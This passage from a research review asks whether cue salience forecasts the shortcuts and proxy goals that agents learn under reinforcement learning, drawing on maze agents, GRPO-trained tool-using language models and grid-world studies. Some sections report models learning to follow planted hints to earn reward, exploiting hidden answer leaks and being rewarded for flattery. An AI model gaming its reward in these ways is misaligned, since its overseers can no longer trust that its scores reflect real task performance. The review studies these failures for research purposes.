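These forecasts are still fitted rather than made in advance, because S comes from the choices of trained agents. No agent trained on green, circles or hollow diamonds, but the weights for these cues also depend on how trained agents responded to them. Brown and Young did not measure salience in a classifier or an untrained network, so nobody knows whether such a measurement would have ranked the cross first.

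### The parallel with animal conditioning

Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which animals learn to expect an outcome such as food after a cue such as a light or a tone. *How common is a common error term?* gives its rule as

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

where ΔV is the change in the strength of the association between a cue and the outcome on one trial. The learning rates α and β belong to the cue and the outcome, λ is the most learning that the outcome can support, and ΣV adds up the strengths of all the cues present. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happens and what the animal expected. All the cues on a trial share the same error, so they compete for it.

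Overshadowing is one result of this competition. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that if two cues appear together before an outcome, the more salient one comes to drive the animal's response more strongly. When both cues start at zero, the formula divides λ between them in proportion to α. Brown and Young's model does the same with a target's colour and shape if training on one has no effect on the other, with the cue's diagonal entry in SSᵀ in place of α and 1/τ in place of λ. In the earlier example, red was worth 0.80 after training on a red diamond but only 0.47 after training on a red cross, because the cross overshadowed it.

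Blocking depends on what the animal has already learned. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes Leon Kamin's experiments, in which an animal first learns that cue A predicts an outcome. The experimenter then presents cue B alongside A, with the same outcome. The animal learns little about B, even though B is paired with the outcome as often as in ordinary conditioning, because A has already removed most of the prediction error. Brown and Young's agents did much the same when they were trained on a red cross after learning to pursue red.

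According to *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, rewarding two previously trained cues together can weaken the response to each, because the animal expects more reward than it receives and the prediction error is negative. Brown and Young's formula implies the same effect. After training on a red diamond and then a blue cross, with initial values of zero, a red cross has a value of about 1.58, which is above the stopping point of 1.43. Further training on the red cross should then lower the values of both red and the cross, even though the agent earns a reward every time it reaches the red cross. Testing this would take a third training stage, and Brown and Young's agents had at most two.

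The Rescorla–Wagner model doesn't represent time within a trial, and it can't explain why an animal learns more slowly about a cue it has previously met without any outcome, as Dudhabhate and Costa note. Its α is also fixed, whereas Sosa and Treviño (2026) argue in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* that salience changes with experience, with cues that reliably precede important outcomes attracting more attention and poor predictors losing it. Brown and Young's model also fixes S, so it can't represent a colour or shape whose salience changes during training.

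Psychologists often estimate α as Brown and Young estimated S, by adjusting it until the model fits the observed learning. But they also have a measure that doesn't depend on the learning they want to predict. Sosa and Treviño describe an experiment by Kaye and Pearce in which untrained rats reared up or touched a bulb when it lit. Kaye and Pearce took these movements as a sign of the light's salience. This measure is imperfect because responses to several cues at once can interfere with each other. An equivalent for agents would have to come from the untrained network and rank the cues in the order that Brown and Young obtained only by fitting.

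## Do language-model agents trained by reinforcement pick up the easiest cue?

Brown and Young's maze agents started from random weights, so a cross meant nothing to them before training. A language model has learned associations between words from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant tag in a question can lead such a model to use a tool it doesn't need.

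The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where a Python interpreter helps. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and there was no reward or penalty for tool calls.

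In each training run, the researchers added one tag to every question of one kind and to none of the other kind. If every factual question carries the tag, the tag indicates when to search exactly as reliably as the question does. The conflict test puts the tag on a maths problem, and the measure is the rise in needless tool calls:

ΔTool = π(T | question with tag) − π(T | same question without tag)

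where π is the rate at which the agent calls tool T, and T is a tool that the question doesn't require.

### Equal correlation, unequal effects

Three tags had some connection with searching: a made-up label resembling an entry in a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between markers. The table shows by how many percentage points each tag raised the search rate on maths problems. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems.

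| Tag on the factual training questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Answer-format instruction | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| "Reference" | 7.7 | 20.1 |

In agents trained without tags, the same additions changed the search rate by less than 2 points, so the effect came from training. Some tags had more influence than others, although all were equally predictive. Their order of influence also differs between the two sets of problems, so no single salience score per tag could account for both columns.

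The agents also kept using the more sensible cue. Even in the most extreme case, the search rate on tagged problems was only 40.1 per cent, so the agent was still responding mostly to the question. Its accuracy on those problems was 83.0 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent without the tag, so anyone looking only at the scores would hardly have noticed the extra searches.

Yang and colleagues also tried three code-related tags on the maths problems: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets. These had very little effect. The script line caused the largest rise in Python calls on factual questions, 5.2 points, but it also caused a rise of 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags.

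### Competence or meaning?

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a tag becomes tied to a tool only if the agent learns to use the tool well. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual validation questions but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent on DeepMath.

But the code tags may have been a poor fit for the Python tool. To separate the two explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, putting the code tags on factual questions and the search tags on maths problems. The table gives the range of ΔTool over three tags and two test sets in each case.

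| | Tag on factual questions (needless searches) | Tag on maths problems (needless Python calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Search tags | 7.7 to 39.2 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Code tags | 0.0 to 3.5 | −0.3 to 5.2 |

Only the search tags on factual questions had a large effect. They did nothing on maths problems, and the code tags had little effect even where the agent had learned to search. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes the shortcut possible and that how well the tag's meaning matches the tool determines how strong the shortcut becomes.

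"Competence" is probably the wrong word in the first half of this conclusion. Before training, the model got about 58 per cent of DeepMath problems right and only about 25 per cent of the factual questions. It was better at maths throughout, but its maths did not improve. GRPO strengthens a tool call only when answers that include the call tend to score higher than the others in their group. Answers that used search probably did so on factual questions, where accuracy more than doubled. If using Python rarely changed whether an answer was right, GRPO would not have made the agent call it more often, with or without a tag. The condition may therefore be that using the tool increased reward during training.

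The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the task the agent learned was also the factual one and the one with the search tool. Training was short, at roughly two passes through the 1,000 questions. A forecaster would need to know whether performance on the maths task would have caught up with more training, and can't infer that from a ranking of tags by salience.

### Salience that comes from pretraining

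Fit in meaning is a kind of salience, since it makes some cues easier to adopt than other equally predictive cues. But it depends on the model as well as the input. A network with random weights has no link between a web-index label and searching. A language model presumably learns that link from its pretraining text.

Salience also differs from extractability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The word is easy to detect, but a method for eliciting a pretrained model's judgements without human labels did no better than chance, because the model doesn't associate the sun with good poetry. A probe for the word would therefore measure something other than its relevance to the model. No reinforcement learning took place, so an agent might still be able to learn the rule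 from reward.

Yang and colleagues judged fit in meaning by eye, so their explanation is partly after the fact. They acknowledge that the answer-format instruction isn't explicitly about searching, but connect it with software that retrieves documents before answering. On DeepMath, that instruction had nearly three times the effect of "reference", even though "reference" suggests looking something up much more strongly.

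Measuring each cue's effect before reinforcement learning, the most obvious way to forecast the result, would also have failed. At that stage, the search tags changed the model's search rate on maths problems by at most 0.4 points, while the script line raised Python calls on factual questions by more than 3 points. A forecast based on these figures would have wrongly favoured the script line. However, the model almost never searched on maths problems before training, so the test could easily have missed a real association between the tags and searching.

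The swapped tags had some effect. After training with the notebook header on factual questions, the header raised searches on DeepMath by 3.5 points. In the agent trained without tags, it lowered them by 2.2 points, so training changed its effect by 5.7 points. The corresponding change for "reference" was 6.7 points. The case for fit in meaning is strongest on GSM8K, where the change was 0.6 points for the header and 18.7 for "reference".

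### A sensitivity measured before training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, ran an experiment better suited to testing a forecast. They used GRPO to train a model to rate the quality of photographs from 1 to 5, rewarding it for agreeing with human ratings. They added one of two versions of a text cue to each prompt. On about 90 per cent of the training images, one version appeared with high ratings and the other with low ratings. A control model received the same cues in shuffled order.

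Li and colleagues measured how much switching between the two versions of a cue changed the rating of the same image, before and after training. They also measured reliance on the cue by taking each trained model's advantage over its control in ranking the images when the cue pointed the right way, and subtracting its advantage when they reversed the cue. A model that had only become better at judging images would score about 0.

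| Cue | Shift in rating before training | Shift after training | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.820 | 1.372 | 0.892 |
| "Good" or "bad" image source | 0.235 | 1.360 | 0.903 |
| Neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once | −0.034 | 0.587 | 0.300 |
| Letter A or B | −0.013 | 0.108 | 0.046 |

The first column separates the two cues that the model came to rely on heavily from the two that it used less. Li and colleagues could have predicted this split from their measurements of the untrained model, but they didn't. The measurements are much less useful for predicting the order within each pair. The preliminary rating started with more than three times the influence of the image source, yet the two ended up about equal. The repeated sentence and the letter both started near zero, but the model came to rely on the sentence far more than on the letter.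 With only four cues, a random guess would pick the correct top two one time in six.

Unlike Yang and colleagues' tags at full correlation, these cues could improve the model's answers. The model can't judge image quality perfectly from the picture, so relying on them somewhat was reasonable. The repeated sentence influenced the model even though its meaning was irrelevant, but the two cues with relevant meanings had much more influence.

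In the control models, which were trained with shuffled cues, the preliminary rating shifted answers by only 0.007, down from 0.820 before training, when using the cue didn't increase reward. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports a related pattern in mathematical reasoning, where reliance on irrelevant features and a measure of causal reasoning moved in opposite directions during reinforcement learning. Neither result suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens reliance on every easy cue.

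Some of the unequal effects don't involve text. In models that take both images and sound, GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format increased the image's influence about twice as much as the sound's, according to *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026).

### When the reward requires the cue

Differences in salience can disappear if the agent needs the cue to earn the reward. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. On 90 per cent of the training questions, the cue pointed to a wrong answer, and choosing it earned the reward.

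Before training, two of the seven cues each swayed the model about 30 per cent of the time, and the other five about 10 per cent on average. After GRPO, every cue did so at least 99 per cent of the time, so the initial difference would not have helped predict the final behaviour. When the researchers left three cues out of the reinforcement learning, the influence of those cues still rose to 69 per cent. The model had apparently learned something like "give the hinted answer" rather than a separate rule for each cue, and a forecaster who treated the seven cues as separate candidates would have missed this. This is a case of a badly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization, because training rewarded the model for following the cue.

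In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the correct answer to hard maths problems in the question's index number. They describe the hint as undetectable by the original model, but the model learned to exploit it when trained with GRPO. It earned more reward than a model trained on clean problems, then failed when the hint was missing or misleading. If a shortcut can replace competence at the task, that competence can't be a general condition for learning shortcuts. Yang and colleagues' condition makes more sense for tags that signal when to do something useful but don't supply the answer.

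Cues can also enter through a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanies correct answers in the reward model's training data. In a similar test in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), an ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.49 for random scores. When the bias was tied to a concept instead of a phrase, the ordinary model's worst-case accuracy was 0.31. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that a standard reward model was particularly vulnerable when a flattering phrase contaminated much of the data. An agent trained on such scores could be rewarded for flattery even if it had no tendency to prefer that cue, so a forecaster would have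 to examine both the reward model and the agent.

### How strong does the correlation have to be?

Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the answer-format instruction at different levels of correlation. The percentage in the table is the share of tagged training questions that were factual, so at 50 per cent the tag carries no information about which tool to use.

| Correlation | Rise in searches on DeepMath | Rise in searches on GSM8K |
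|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

At 80 per cent, the tag was less predictive than the question itself, but the agent still used it, much as image classifiers can favour an available cue over a more predictive one. The effect disappeared between 80 and 70 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold, but leave open whether it would appear with other cues or longer training. Each row comes from a single run with one seed, so the drop could easily occur at a different point in another run. The contrast between the top three rows and the bottom three is harder to attribute to chance.

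In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. A spurious feature gains weight either because it directly predicts the better answer or because it accompanies a feature that really matters. More data from the same source removes neither cause. This suggests that reliance on the spurious feature would decline gradually rather than suddenly as the correlation weakens. A short GRPO run may behave differently, however, so theory doesn't settle whether agents trained by reinforcement pick up the easiest cue.

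A threshold of 70 or 80 per cent looks surprisingly low beside the CoinRun results. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of CoinRun levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, whereas 20 per cent of exceptions left about half of the tag's effect on DeepMath and most of it on GSM8K. The amount of reward lost through a mistake may explain the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary reward maximization can lead to goal misgeneralization when situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare enough, because pursuing the proxy is then almost optimal. If such situations make up a share ε of training and the agent loses reward c in each, it loses εc on average. Missing a coin loses the whole reward for a level, but a needless search can lose none, in which case even frequent exceptions give the agent little reason to change.

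Another of Yang and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. The increase in searches shrank to 0.3 points or less for all three search tags. The tags still had the same meaning and the same correlation with factual questions, but following them now reduced the reward when the search was judged unnecessary.

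### A tool is not a goal

An agent that searches the web during a maths problem is still trying to solve the problem, but it has learned a poor habit in how it does so. Yang and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a tag can give an agent a new goal. Their questions and tags were also artificial, and six tags are too few to establish why some have more influence than others.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies language-model agents in grid worlds, bears more directly on goals. An agent that needed a key to unlock a door succeeded every time, but a key-like object that served no purpose also influenced its behaviour. The researchers conjecture that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training data, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

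Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent had earned rewards with keys in the same game. If the conjecture about the language model is right, its bias toward keys came instead from pretraining, and someone could detect it before any reinforcement learning in the grid world. Detecting it wouldn't be enough to forecast a proxy goal, because further training might strengthen the bias or remove it, as training with shuffled cues removed the influence of Li and colleagues' preliminary ratings.

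## Why might the comparison fail when an agent gathers its own data?

An agent's data change with its policy, so quantities that a researcher can hold fixed for a classifier, such as how often a cue goes with the right answer, can shift during training. How much this reduces the accuracy of a forecast based on salience depends heavily on the game, the training method and the choice of levels.

### Predictivity depends on the policy

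Imagine 1,000 rooms, each containing a lamp and some food. The food is beside the lamp in 900 rooms and elsewhere in the other 100. One agent always heads for the lamp. It finds the food in all 900 rooms where the two are together, and in 5 of the others because it takes a wrong turn. Of its 905 rewards, 900 are beside the lamp, or 99.4 per cent. A second agent ignores the lamp and finds the food in half the rooms of each kind. Of its 500 rewards, 450 are beside the lamp, or 90 per cent.

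The rooms are the same for both agents, but the lamp looks like a better sign of food in the first agent's record of successes. An agent that starts to favour the lamp also produces data that make the lamp look more predictive. This couldn't happen with Hermann and colleagues' classifiers, because the researchers fixed each cue's predictivity in advance.

But the 99.4 per cent figure excludes the lamp-follower's 95 trips to a lamp with no food beside it. When those are included, 900 of its 995 visits to the lamp led to food, or 90.5 per cent. Whether training gives the lamp too much weight depends on how the training method handles the 95 failed trips.

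REINFORCE without a critic, the method that Elliott and colleagues used, makes no adjustment after a wasted trip, because it multiplies each adjustment by the return, which is 0 for a wasted trip. With a critic, the method multiplies by the advantage, which is the return minus the critic's estimate. If the critic can't distinguish the two kinds of room, it will estimate 0.905 in both. Each success then has a weight of 0.095 and each wasted trip a weight of −0.905, so of 1,000 trips, the 95 wasted ones together weigh as much as the 905 successes.

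Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the general rule:

A = (1 − P)(Q − Q′)

where A is the advantage of taking a certain action in a certain situation. P is how often this combination occurs among all those that the network's internal representation lumps together, Q is its expected return, and Q′ is the average return of the others. For a trip to the lamp in an ordinary room, P is 0.9, Q is 1 and Q′ is 0.05, which gives 0.095 again. The factor 1 − P makes rare experiences count for more.

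In three simple environments, Suau found that agents trained on raw returns failed when they had to leave their usual paths, while agents trained on advantages coped. Subtracting the critic's estimate does not change the average update over unlimited data, but it helps in practice because each real update uses a limited batch. If each batch covered 10 rooms, about 35 per cent of batches would include no room with the food away from the lamp, and without a critic such a batch would push the agent strongly towards the lamp.

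Even with a critic, the agent learns from a wasted trip only that the lamp was the wrong place to go. Only the 5 lucky finds show what to do instead. If the critic learns to recognize the rooms where the lamp misleads, it will predict a return of 0.05 there, and each lucky find will get a weight of 0.95. But there are only 5 in 1,000 episodes, and there will be fewer as the agent makes fewer wrong turns.

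### Correlations that the agent creates

In the lamp example, the designer built the correlation into the rooms, but an agent can also create one. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023) and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it while walking to the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal of the same colour, −1 for entering the other, and −0.1 for each step.

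A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so the network no longer needs its memory of the signal to get the reward. Researchers tested this by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. After sliding, agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal. Their performance on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once they settled on their preferred paths.

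If the cues are measured on agents placed at random in the maze, location does not predict the right goal. If they are measured on agents following the finished policy, location predicts the goal perfectly, even though the maze is the same. Anyone who bases a forecast on predictivity therefore has to specify whose behaviour produced the data.

In a second environment, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. During training, the agent always started near the key, so it had the key by the time it approached the door. The PPO agents did badly when they started near the door instead. An agent that walks up to the door without the key may only be using its location as a sign that it has the key, even though the door appears to be its goal. Similarly, the Pong agents may have used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

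The problem largely disappears if the training data are varied enough. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and its agents coped with all three test environments when the buffer held 100,000 steps. In the icy maze they did worse when it held only the latest 10,000, because nearly all of those came from the settled policy. PPO agents also coped with the icy maze if 20 per cent of their actions during training were replaced with random ones, but this wasn't enough in the corridor. Suau later found that using advantages helps, but they can't fully solve the problem, because PPO normally already uses a critic to estimate them. Suau's later experiments also show that batch size and how the advantages are scaled affect what the network learns.

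Policy confounding has little bearing on CoinRun, where the coin and the wall go together whichever way the agent plays.

### Returns in place of labels

For each training picture, a classifier's weights change in the direction that makes the correct label more probable. An agent has no correct labels. Elliott and colleagues write the direction of its adjustment as the policy gradient:

∇R = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) ]

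Here R is the expected return, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to its chosen action aₜ after observing oₜ. Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, ∇ is the direction to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest, and E averages over episodes played with the current policy.

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the gradient a classifier would use if its label were the agent's own action. This is the best reason to expect findings on classifiers to carry over. If the food is beside the lamp, a step towards one is a step towards the other, and the same return multiplies the gradient whichever one the agent is following. Training will then strengthen whichever connections raise the probability of that step fastest, and a large, bright lamp should have the same advantage over a small piece of food as a large circle had over a small square.

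When an agent gathers its own data, training adjusts each action, on average, in proportion to both its advantage and how often the agent takes it. If two actions have the same advantage, but an untrained agent takes one 10 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, training initially strengthens the first ten times as fast. An untrained agent will therefore learn first about rewards it can reach by accident. Even a very conspicuous target may have no influence early on if the agent never reaches it.

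Delay matters because the return discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.97, a step taken 30 steps before the reward gets 0.40 times the weight of the final step, compared with 0.74 times for a discount factor of 0.99. A cue visible only at the start of a long route therefore receives weaker reinforcement than one beside the target, even if a classifier would learn both equally fast. In Elliott and colleagues' experiments, changing the discount factor alone made some networks skip the corner stage.

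Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, provide stronger evidence on how much the density of reward matters. They gave a network similar to a language model the links of two separate chains, in arbitrary order, and a starting point on one of them. The network could write down any number of intermediate points before reaching the end of a chain. It received a reward of 1 if this was the end of the chain containing the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

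A simple one-layer network provably learns to follow the chain link by link if enough of the training examples start near the end. If almost none do, learning becomes infeasible for long chains, because the network's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

In both long and short chains, the useful cue is the link that leads on from the current point. A network given a correct label for every step could presumably learn this cue as easily from long chains as from short ones. But when the only reward comes at the end, an untrained network succeeds too rarely on long chains to learn much. Probing the untrained network would measure how easily it can read the link, but would not reveal this difference.

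The same work complicates the argument about delay, because it shows that an agent can come to prefer short routes even without discounting. The reward did not depend on the number of steps, so a network that wandered back and forth along the right chain could earn as much as one that went straight to the end, yet training still produced the direct route. The proof covers one task and a much simplified network, though the researchers also ran experiments with Qwen language models on mathematics. The proof also concerns whether a network learns a useful cue at all, not which of two goals it adopts.

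When each episode is a single choice among a few actions and the agent tries all of them often, neither delay nor density makes much difference, and reinforcement learning is close to classification with noisy labels. It resembles classification much less in a long maze.

### Early experience can count for more

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can overfit their first experiences so badly that they learn little from later ones. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic, which has a replay buffer and normally updates the network once per environment step. In the test condition, they collected 100 steps, updated the network 100,000 times on that data, and then returned to normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

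The later data were not necessarily the cause. In another experiment, the researchers updated an agent nine times per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to an agent with fresh weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from them.

A bad start can also harm a classifier, but it doesn't change the rest of the classifier's training data. A badly trained agent collects worse data, which makes it even harder to recover.

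If the first cue to gain influence tends to keep it, the untrained network is the right one to measure when predicting which cue that will be. But an untrained agent's first rewards depend partly on luck. With one random seed, it may come across food in a dark corner within its first hundred steps, and with another it may find food only beside lamps. Measuring the network can't show which will happen, so the forecast may have to be a probability.

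Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reset the last layers of the network periodically and keep the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised the average score of the middle half of the results from 0.380 to 0.478. On a set of simulated control tasks, it raised the same average for soft actor-critic from 501 to 656. These results show that something in the weights had held many agents back, but not that the agents had relied on the wrong cue, because the tasks did not set two cues against each other.

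The bias isn't universal either. On a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, the ordinary agent consistently succeeded and resets didn't help much. All the methods tested reuse old experience from a buffer, whereas PPO makes a few updates on each batch and then discards it. Both Langosco and colleagues and Brown and Young trained their agents with PPO, so this kind of overtraining probably doesn't explain why Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences. Elliott and colleagues' networks, which also learned only from fresh batches, stopped following "go to the corner" after enough training.

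A replay buffer seems to protect agents in *Bad Habits* but endanger them in the robot experiment. The two results are compatible. In *Bad Habits*, the large buffer preserved experience from many different policies, including the early random ones, which kept the agents from depending on one path. In the robot experiment, the network trained far too many times on 100 steps. The effect of early experience on an agent depends on how varied it is, how often training reuses it, and when it happened.

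### What acting can and cannot separate

So far, gathering its own data has mostly made an agent harder to predict, but acting can also expose a false cue that passive data don't reveal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. The images it learns from include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings very well. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking.

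The network has learned to treat an effect of braking as its cause. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the light and the braking would occur together in those too.

The researchers produced the same failure in several games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Atari's Pong, they displayed it as a small symbol on the screen. The network with the symbol predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the network without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the human driver better than a network without them, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

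These networks failed although they did better on ordinary tests with new recordings. A conflict test on pictures could have revealed the problem, and so can letting the network act. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the expert with any chosen subset of cues switched off. They then let it play with different subsets switched off, recorded the total reward for each episode, and made the subsets with higher rewards more likely to be used in later trials. In two simple control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol.

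An agent trained by reinforcement gets this kind of correction in ordinary training, because if it waits for the brake light, it crashes and loses reward. Schulte and Poupart (2024) give a more general argument in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, using the example of a coach who learns from watching a hockey player. An injury affects both whether the player shoots and whether the shot goes in, so a coach who doesn't know about the injury, as the player does, can misjudge the value of shooting. An agent that learns from its own actions is in the player's position, because nothing hidden from it influences both its choice and the reward. The average reward it observes after an action, given everything it observed beforehand, is therefore the reward that the action causes.

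This is compatible with the finding that an agent's own policy can create false correlations, because it holds only when the agent uses "everything that it observed". In the maze with the coloured signal, a network that stops using the signal no longer meets that condition. The signal still influences both the agent's path and which goal gives a reward, so the agent's location now misleads it, as the player's shots mislead the coach.

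A correct estimate of what an action causes also doesn't determine which goal the agent will learn. In CoinRun, going to the right-hand end does cause the reward during training, but that doesn't show which property of that place led to the reward.

An agent can't find out by acting which cue the reward depends on if the cues coincide in every state it can reach. Suppose one policy heads for the coin and another for the end wall, and both are in the same direction throughout training. The two policies choose the same action in the starting state. They therefore reach the same next states with the same probabilities, where they again choose the same action, and so on until the episode ends, so their returns are identical. More exploration won't help, because the cues coincide in every state it could lead to.

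The comparison with classifiers should hold best when the rewards don't distinguish between the coin and the wall. Which cue the agent follows then depends on its starting weights, how easily it can extract each cue, and chance. This case still differs from classification because an agent may learn a habit that uses no cue, such as "go right", and because the actor and the critic can come to depend on different cues.

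If the agent could carry the lamp away from the food, it could reach states that separate the cues. But an agent that already earns the full reward has no incentive to move the lamp. Whether it does so depends on how much it explores, so even in this case a forecaster needs to know more than how easily the agent can extract each cue.

### Which levels the agent trains on

The simplest way to separate two goals is to include levels in which they conflict. The proxy's average loss is then αc, where α is the share of such levels and c is the reward lost in each. In the lamp example, α is 0.1. When the goals conflict, the lamp-follower collects 0.05 per room and the best possible agent collects 1, so c is 0.95 and the average loss is 0.095.

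*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this argument precise. It assumes only that training gets within some margin ε of the best average return, since real training rarely finds the best possible policy. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the margin pursues the proxy perfectly. With a margin of 0.1, the lamp-follower is such a policy.

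The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Its proof assumes nothing about the learner's inductive biases, which include salience. A forecaster could use α and ε to judge how much freedom the rewards leave in which proxy is learned, though in practice nobody knows ε before training. If a proxy loses more than the margin, training that reaches the margin rules it out, however salient its cue is. If it loses less, salience may determine whether the agent learns it.

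The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst case. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is greatest, and the agent tries to keep this greatest regret as small as possible. Against the lamp-follower, the adversary would choose only rooms with the food away from the lamp, and the average regret would rise from 0.095 to 0.95 because these rooms would no longer be rare. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on any new mixture of the same levels.

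The researchers compared two ways of choosing levels in practice. Domain randomization draws new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. Regret-based selection stores levels in which the agent's regret seems high and trains on those. One version, robust prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels.

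The program estimates regret by subtracting the agent's recent average return from the highest return it has achieved on that level. For comparison, the researchers calculated the true maximum return with an algorithm that solves each level exactly. They trained agents with PPO in three grid games, varied α from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and tested the agents on levels that separate the goals.

| Game | Proxy goal | Separating levels needed with domain randomization | Result of regret-based selection |
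|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | The top left corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | A dish that usually holds the cheese | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting more keys than the agent can use | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every positive share with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

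ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. The reason it failed with estimated regret in Keys and Chests is fairly clear. The separating levels had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent seldom achieved a high return there by luck. The highest recorded return was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too small, and the adversary passed over these levels even though the agent most needed to train on them.

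The shares needed with domain randomization differ by a factor of ten, and moving 2 per cent of the coins was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun. The α argument doesn't explain these differences by itself, because both the loss per level and the margin ε may vary between games. The corner may also be an easier proxy to learn than the dish. If so, difficulty seeing the cheese isn't the reason, because the input gives each kind of object its own channel.

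Domain randomization keeps the share of separating levels fixed, as in a labelled dataset. Regret-based selection usually raises that share when the agent pursues the proxy, because the agent does badly in those levels. A forecaster might correctly identify the corner as the easiest cue and still be wrong about the trained agent's goal, because the adversary would keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent changed. The same could happen to a classifier if someone kept adding pictures it got wrong, so this difference comes from how people usually train the two systems, not from the systems themselves.

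The adversary can't choose levels that separate the goals if there are none to choose from. When α was 0, neither method could find such a level among those the generator produced. ACCEL still prevented goal misgeneralization in a further experiment with α at 0, because there its edits could create levels that separated the goals.

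## Which experiments would turn salience into an advance prediction?

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* comes closest to an advance test, with an experiment on GPT-2. The researchers measured how easily the model could extract two features of a prompt, a target and a spurious one. They then used PPO to reward it for positive text when the target was present and negative text when it was absent. In training, the spurious feature always accompanied the target. On test prompts with only one of the two features, the model earned more reward in tasks where the target was relatively easy to extract.

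The researchers also let the spurious feature appear without the target in some training prompts. In the three tasks where the target was harder to extract than the spurious feature, the model did well only once such prompts made up 1, 5 and 50 per cent of the data, respectively. The required share rose as the code-length ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.57 to 0.19, although three tasks would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

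This is still not an advance prediction, because the researchers tested for a correlation and did not set a probability for each task beforehand. They also discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. The prompts came from a fixed dataset, so the model's outputs could not affect which prompts it received next.

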